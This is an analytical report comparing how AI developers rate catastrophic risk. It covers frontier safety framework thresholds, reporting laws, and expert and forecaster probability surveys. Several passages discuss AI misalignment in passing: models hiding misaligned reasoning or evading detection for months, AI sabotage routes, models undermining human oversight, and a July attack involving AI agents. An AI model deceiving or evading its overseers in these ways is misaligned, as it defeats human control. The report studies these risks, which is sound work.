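METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of these assessments and had access to material that Anthropic did not publish. For the pilot, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", though Anthropic had written "very low". Neither phrase is tied to a scale, so readers cannot tell whether the difference in wording reflects a disagreement.

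METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests in the report might not reveal. METR still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It recommended, among other things, better tracking of incidents, more tests and filtering of training data.

METR also reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found some of the subclaims weak. Its agreement is meaningful because it had a real opportunity to disagree, but it supports the conclusion more than the argument. The conclusion could be correct partly because the model was not yet very capable.

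METR was more critical of another part of the February *Risk Report*. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and criticised its analytical rigour. This is a criticism of the argument and does not imply that the risk was high.

Anthropic gave its most confident February rating in the shortest of the four risk sections. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", the only one of the four ratings without a qualification such as "not negligible". The section was five pages long, compared with about 45 for misalignment. Anthropic mainly argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the necessary work. That may well have been true, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a model would be if it automated a large part of the work and sped up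 the rest.

By August, Anthropic was rating the risk from automated research "low" as well, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). But it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted by Axios. In one newer test, models look for the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos 5 succeeded on 50.3% and Model 2 on 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

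In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. A few months later, METR estimated from inside the company that progress had roughly doubled in speed. A risk rating based on what current models cannot do may need revising within months.

Since April, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time. An outside review would have been especially useful here because the report's formal argument was new and METR had recently found a serious weakness in a simpler argument.

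### Three objections and how Anthropic answers them

A common objection is that Anthropic relies too much on not having seen evidence of danger. In February it argued, roughly, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar in training and ability to Opus 4.5. Customers had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, and nobody had seen signs that it was pursuing such goals.

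Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning works only if the earlier model is similar and not dramatically less capable, so it cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. A model might also avoid detection so carefully that it did nothing suspicious for many months, and its good record would then prove little. Anthropic considered this very unlikely without some earlier failure that gave a warning. For Mythos Preview, it gave the comparison with earlier models less weight because the jump in ability was larger than usual. This was the right adjustment, but it means the argument is weakest for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, which are the ones that most need a safety argument.

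Critics also object to the closed list of routes to harm. Mowshowitz considers the eight routes plausible, but thinks that dealing with them shows little about unlisted dangers. He would find the list more convincing if Anthropic had chosen its safeguards first and then checked them against dangers it had not planned for.

He argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents in July was such a case, since much of the harm was a side effect of pursuing something else. Anthropic's definitions do cover some side effects. In April it included harm from misaligned actions "whether or not the increase in risk is intended by the model". But the eight routes mostly describe deliberate interference, and he finds many of them cartoonish. Anthropic replies that the list is representative of the risks it means to cover, and that its monitoring would often catch other problems too. The second point is stronger,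 because monitoring for unexplained behaviour does not depend on listing the right routes in advance.

The third objection is that the ratings cover only current models. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, a month before publication, and Mowshowitz would like future reports to include projections. Anthropic considers some future harm, since several of the eight routes involve a current model making a later one more dangerous. But it does not rate the risk from a more capable model that might be only months away.

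Anthropic commented on future models in April, in a passage of the Mythos Preview update about keeping future risks low. The first version seemed to claim that there was an achievable way to deal with future alignment risks in general. Anthropic changed the wording three days later, after criticism. According to the changelog, the passage concerned only failures similar to those it had identified in Mythos Preview, "not all future alignment risks". In the corrected text, Anthropic says that it must make faster progress on safeguards if risks are to stay low, and that it sees an achievable path to significant improvement for "at least" the failures it has identified.

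The correction matters because the original wording could reassure a reader about problems that no one had yet seen, while the new wording covers only problems like those Anthropic had already found. Anthropic also disclosed mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in that document.

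### Do other developers publish such a rating?

Other large developers do not appear to publish regular ratings of the catastrophic risk that remains from all their models once safeguards are in place. OpenAI's most prominent public judgements are about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. In August, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reports. That judgement was about capability, and a model with dangerous capabilities could still pose little risk if its safeguards are strong.

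Developers also assess different categories of risk. Cyberattacks are central to OpenAI's judgement of Astra, but they are not one of the main threats in Anthropic's August report, even though cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating. So nobody can use Anthropic's "low" to rank it against its competitors. A company that publishes no rating avoids the headlines that followed when Anthropic raised its rating, but it has not shown that its risk is lower.

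## How do thresholds and reporting laws treat severity and likelihood?

Most large AI companies decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by checking whether it has crossed a capability threshold, as OpenAI did for Astra. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Companies base the thresholds on abilities that could lead to severe harm, so the thresholds reflect severity but barely reflect likelihood. New laws require some of these companies to report on catastrophic risk, and the European rules also call for an estimate of probability.

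### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

OpenAI has two levels of threshold, "High" and "Critical". Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons takes four steps:

1. OpenAI starts from a threat scenario, in this case terrorists without a state behind them who use known biological or chemical agents.
2. It works out which ability would make the scenario more likely. Here, a model would have to give "meaningful" help to a novice with basic technical training, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021.
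3. It tests for the ability with automated evaluations, and decides in advance which score would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because attackers might get round the refusals. If they need more evidence, they can turn to slower studies, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators.
4. It chooses safeguards for models that cross the threshold. These can make a model refuse dangerous requests, help staff to catch misuse, or limit access to trusted users.

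OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. Evidence that a model has an ability is therefore stronger than evidence that it lacks one.

OpenAI sets a threshold for a threat only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Plausible" means only that someone can identify a causal path to the harm, so a one-in-a-million path qualifies just as a one-in-ten path does. The lack of a threshold doesn't mean a harm would be small, because the requirement that a threat be measurable can exclude very severe harms. For example, OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can fully study the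 subject without classified information. It plans to consult the US government and strengthen safeguards if a model shows relevant abilities.

### Five frameworks compared

The table covers the frameworks of five developers, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those two along with ten others.

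| Developer | Domains | How severe the harm must be | How likelihood appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | "Severe", or "significant" for lower levels, without a figure for either | "Expected harm"; any increase in likelihood must be "acceptable" |
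| Anthropic, February 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Existential threats or destabilised global systems | Harm should not become "significantly more likely" |
| Meta, 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological weapons | Named outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | The model must "uniquely enable" the outcome |
| xAI, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberterrorism; loss of control | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | No acceptable probability |

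OpenAI and xAI quantify the harm, but neither says what probability of that harm it would accept. Google's wording is closer to the safety engineers' definition of risk, because "expected harm" normally means severity multiplied by probability, but Google gives no figure for either. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability.

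The companies also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Under Meta's 2025 wording, a model could arguably stay below the threshold because a rival's model already offered the same help. OpenAI and Google instead consider rivals when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

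Anthropic and OpenAI set very different thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. One of OpenAI's two signs of Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up on the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which would be right at Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold figure. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but the same evidence could lead one company to announce that a model had reached a threshold and another to announce that it had not.

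Developers can also drop a domain from their policies. Anthropic's earlier policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons and kept cyber operations under assessment, but version 3.0 includes none of these. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, found no explanation for the change and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, Anthropic dropped these domains because of a judgement about likelihood that readers can't see.

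### "Reached", "not reached" and "cannot rule out"

When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, it has evidence that the model has the ability the threshold describes. "Not reached" should mean that the company has good evidence the model lacks that ability. "Cannot rule out" means that its tests no longer give it enough confidence to say the model is below the threshold.

OpenAI's 2026 decisions on cyber capability refer to two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks for attackers, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

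In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber as a precaution, the first model it had treated this way. It assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The tests were only a few days old, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the threshold.

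OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to "reached", and the difference may have mattered. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework doesn't specify whether "cannot rule out" triggers the halt. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the revision was still under way in mid-August. In practice, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue with monitoring. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power.

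Whether a precaution is worthwhile depends on both the size of the harm and the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if the model is dangerous. They are worth the money if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the loss would be $100 billion, they are worth it above 0.01%. A company could therefore act on "cannot rule out" while privately thinking that the model probably lacks the ability. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out whether the model has it, and readers may never learn whether the precaution was necessary.

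Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers help with new weapons for stronger groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. CB-2 applies only if the potential damage is also far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

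Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold for known weapons. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least that strong for models that cross CB-1.

In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both judgements can be correct, because CB-2 also requires the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. But neither "significantly" nor "far beyond" is quantified, so an outsider with the same test results could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself saw that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached.

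### What a threshold leaves out

A threshold gives the point at which harm becomes severe, but not how much worse it could get. The invented accident from the first section had a 9.9% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 100 million. It has a 10% chance of meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and the average death toll when it does is about a million. Without the worst outcome, the chance would still be 9.9%, but the average death toll would be 10,000, about a hundred times lower.

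More levels would help, but companies have only a few. OpenAI has nothing above Critical, and Google has a single critical level for each kind of misuse. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic used to describe safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities and now describes them only for the next level. Anthropic considered the older approach too rigid. That is understandable when nobody knows what future models will be like, but the change leaves the most extreme outcomes without a plan that outsiders can examine.

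Risk also exists below a threshold, and it depends on more than ability. In general:

added harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

A model below a capability threshold can do more damage than one above it. For example, a freely available model just below the threshold might raise a novice's chance of building a weapon from 1% to 2%. If 1,000 people try, it adds ten successful attempts. A stronger model above the threshold might raise the chance from 1% to 11%, but if its developer restricts access and only 50 people try, it adds five. Only the stronger model needs extra safeguards. Google's rules define the risk from a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels.

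Google narrowed this gap in April 2026 by adding "tracked" levels for weapons and misalignment, which cover significant but less severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that a model is less likely to cross a critical level between rounds of testing. A model reaches one of the tracked levels if it is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. A critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but points out that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI, by contrast, removed its "low" and "medium" ratings in 2025 because they had made no difference to its work.

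July's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, shows that models below OpenAI's top level, Critical, can break into a real company. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, took no part in the attack. The attack did far too little damage to count as severe harm.

OpenAI has since relied less on thresholds alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. The company now also writes safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A list of dangerous abilities alone could not have justified that decision, because a model's behaviour also matters.

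### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories commit to more analysis than the state laws in California and New York require. They model how a risk could lead to harm, estimate the probability and severity of that harm, and compare the result with acceptance criteria they set in advance. The criteria must include a safety margin and measurable risk tiers, which are normally based on capabilities. Each company explains its conclusions in a model report for the EU's AI Office.

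A company may express its estimates as a probability distribution, a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word. Anthropic's "low" could therefore meet the requirement for an estimate. The Code also leaves each company to choose how much risk is acceptable.

| Rules | In force | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Summaries, where they are needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks and model reports |
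| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The framework and a report on each new model, with some redactions | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The framework and a report on each new model, with some redactions | Incident reports |

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and decides whether a model has reached them. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. Neither state sets a maximum level of risk or requires a company to estimate a probability.

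California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation. It would be much easier to show that a company had broken a promise to keep the success rate of certain attacks on its safeguards below 1% than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

Illinois' SB 315 adds audits. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its published account matches its internal records. An auditor would find it harder to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unless the company had already written down how much risk it would accept.

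OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their legal documents separate from their main safety policies, whose definitions of harm are more demanding. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching any threshold in its developer's main policy.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how the company identifies risks, including unknown ones; how it analyses them, including whether it states how much risk it will accept; its safeguards; and its governance, such as audits and board oversight. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard.

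| Developer | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

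A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would still score only 39% for analysis, so copying competitors would not fix how companies treat severity and likelihood. None of the twelve developers scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, or for having a process to find kinds of risk not yet on its list.

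Some developers use parts of a better method. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but it does not seem to connect the scores to particular threat scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from "low" to "very high", but it had the lowest overall score, 8%.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not how safe their models are. A company can score well by making detailed promises that it then breaks, and one with good private practices scores badly if its document is short. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it looked at more than written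 commitments.

Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions the study scored. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had earned it credit, and added regular risk reports, so its new version could score higher or lower.

### Would a numerical limit help?

In their guidance for large aircraft, US and European regulators set lower probability limits for more severe failures. A "major" failure condition may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Regulators derived the last figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. The aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or about one per 10 million flight hours. Regulators divided that rate among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft.

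The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for acceptable accident rates are one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation and one large early release of radioactivity in 100,000. If 400 reactors exactly met the first benchmark, one of them would suffer core damage every 25 years on average.

Stelling and colleagues argue that an AI company without a stated risk limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see or challenge that level. A stated limit would also make it clear when a company relaxed its standards.

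It could also determine how good the safeguards must be. Suppose ten groups a year seriously try to use a model for a mass-casualty attack, and each would have a 1% chance of succeeding with the model's full help. Without safeguards, one attack would succeed every ten years on average. The safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to reduce that to one every 10,000 years.

The main objection is that the same calculation depends on how many groups try each year, which nobody knows. If 100 try, the safeguards must stop 99.99%, but the true number could also be ten or zero. Aviation regulators could start from an accident record, but AI has no record of comparable disasters.

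Testing would not easily fill the gap. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. It could run that many automated attacks, but real attackers adapt and may find a method that none of the trials included. New models also arrive every few months, so the evidence would quickly go out of date.

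Google says its risk assessments are partly subjective because the science is still developing, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk to balance "safety with innovation". Both Google and Anthropic argue that one developer's protections achieve much less if its competitors do not adopt them. A risk limit for each company would also not limit the total risk, since ten companies that each met it could together create up to ten times as much risk as one company.

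These are strong reasons against a legal limit of, say, one in 10,000 a year, because neither a company nor a regulator could show whether a model met it. They are much weaker reasons for a company not to state how much risk it would accept, because that is a decision about values and needs no accident record. Ziosi and colleagues place this decision in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has analysed a particular risk. A company could publish its limit with a wide range for its estimate of the actual risk, and admit that the range extends beyond the limit.

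Some useful criteria don't need a probability. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". An AI company could similarly require that no single failed safeguard be enough to allow a catastrophe. OpenAI already aims to depend less on any one safeguard by using several layers. If it adopted the stricter requirement, an auditor could test it by assuming that each layer fails in turn and checking whether the others would still prevent the harm.

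## What probabilities do experts and forecasters give, and why do they differ?

A company that published a risk limit would still need an estimate of the risk to compare with it. Most published estimates are judgements that researchers collect through surveys and forecasting panels. For the years to 2030, the estimates range from a fraction of 1% to more than 20%. Much of that range exists because the questions describe very different events.

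### The Delphi study

The highest of these figures come from the Delphi study of 272 experts that Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT, ran between September and November 2025 and published in June 2026. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI governance and risk. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

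For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. The table shows the average share of points given to the catastrophic level.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
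|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual, five stayed above 10% with pragmatic efforts: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic efforts short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The second column therefore shows that experts expect some measures to help, but not which ones.

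### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and its models

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how people and machines predict events, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, 2025). In an early round, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

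Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today means over 800 million people. In the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe. They also estimated this chance for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

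In September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models similar questions and published the answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The last row of the table gives the median of the four models' answers.

| Chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
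| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In its summary, FRI says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio is about twelve for 2030.

FRI argues that the models are worth listening to because one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July. But the benchmark can only score questions that have already resolved, and no question about the death of a tenth of humanity has. The models' forecasts also differ. For 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%,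 a far narrower range than among human experts. Even such close agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same writing, presumably including earlier surveys of human experts. The 241 answers may therefore amount to only a few independent ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered a smaller disaster with a specific cause. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the paper, gives the median expert's figures as 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% a year if AI matched teams of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting. Over five years, the chance would be about 1.5% at the baseline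 rate and 7% at the higher one. AI matching the expert teams is now plausible, given the virology results in the *International AI Safety Report*.

Experts also estimated that the risk would fall back close to the baseline if two safeguards were combined. The leading models would be kept proprietary and protected against attempts to get round their refusals, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would be made to screen customers and orders. This result is more useful to an official than a probability alone, because it connects a particular ability to a particular harm and to measures that a government could adopt.

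### The earlier record

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and subject experts debate one another before giving final answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert in AI or a related field gave 3%. Individual answers varied widely, and among 88 superforecasters the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

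Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023, it asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no end date, and a version limited to the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%. On another question, about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

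In the 2022 edition, researchers gave a median 10% chance that human failure to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, but a median 5% chance that AI would cause it in any way. These can't both be right, because the second outcome includes the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, and many answers cluster at round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the groups could have moved the median from one to the other. A twofold difference between surveys of this kind therefore probably means very little.

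In an older survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts put the chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This figure is higher, but it is for a vaguer event, since "bad" could cover mass unemployment as well as extinction.

### From 21.5% to 0.3%

The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the FRI panel's 0.3% for all AI-caused catastrophes by 2030. The difference in forecast periods explains almost none of this gap, because one starts in late 2025, the other in mid-2026, and both end in 2030. Comparing the Delphi figures with FRI's 2% by 2050 understates the gap, because the 2% covers 20 more years.

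The definition of catastrophe explains much more of the difference. FRI defines a catastrophe as killing over 800 million people, about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million. Disasters that kill a million people are not especially rare, and Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a natural pandemic on that scale at 22% over ten years. The Delphi study also counts harm without deaths, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. FRI asked about democracy separately, so the 0.3% does not include that risk. FRI's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

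FRI's own panel shows how much a definition can matter. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is 50 times the same panel's figure for a global catastrophe by 2030. The threshold of 50 deaths is far below the Delphi study's million, but both use the same $100 billion damage threshold.

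That money threshold may also be easier to reach than it sounds. During pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. AI is responsible for only some of those losses, and an expert may have had a single event in mind. But an expert who added up five years of AI-assisted fraud could reasonably give a high probability of "catastrophe" without expecting anything that would ordinarily be called one. A commenter on *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the team's summary of the study, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes and not only AI. If they would not, experts may have attributed to AI some harm that would happen anyway.

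Estimates also depend on which experts are surveyed. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that each participant rated the risks they work on. Kestin and Soares (2026) provide an extreme case of self-selection in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. After the event, the median estimate among 89 participants was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded.

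Superforecasters often give lower numbers than subject experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is larger than it would be between typical experts and superforecasters. But superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts did, 70%, for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

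Another difference is that the Delphi experts considered 24 risks one by one, while FRI's panel answered a single question about the total. Psychologists have found that people usually judge an event more probable when someone lists the ways it could happen. Splitting an argument into steps has the opposite effect. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the final answer. Three premises at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of 73%. Splitting each premise into three parts, again at 90% each, reduces it to 39%. He adds that using very few premises can hide how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold.

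Finally, the Delphi figures are means, while FRI's are medians. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 12%. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.9%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates that in the 2022 tournament's data on extinction, the choice between common averages changed the result by a factor of 12 to 179, depending on the cause.

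Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Whether the mean is misleading depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50%. The median is a better guide to what a typical expert believes, and one alarmed or careless answer can't move it far.

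Researchers would have to ask the same people both questions to learn exactly how much each difference contributes. The difference in definition probably contributes the most, since it alone produced a fiftyfold gap within FRI's panel. The two studies are therefore largely compatible, and using the Delphi result as evidence that FRI's experts are complacent means comparing a costly disaster with the death of a tenth of humanity.

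### Percentages or odds

The format of the question can change the answer far more than any of this, even when the event stays the same. In a survey of 912 US college graduates alongside the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and of extinction caused by AI 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

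FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Percentages may lead people to choose a number between 1 and 99, so that someone who means "hardly possible" writes 1% or 2%. The examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, may have lowered the answers. Most respondents had probably never formed a belief precise enough to be called either 2% or 1 in 30 million, so the lower figure is probably not what they had believed all along.

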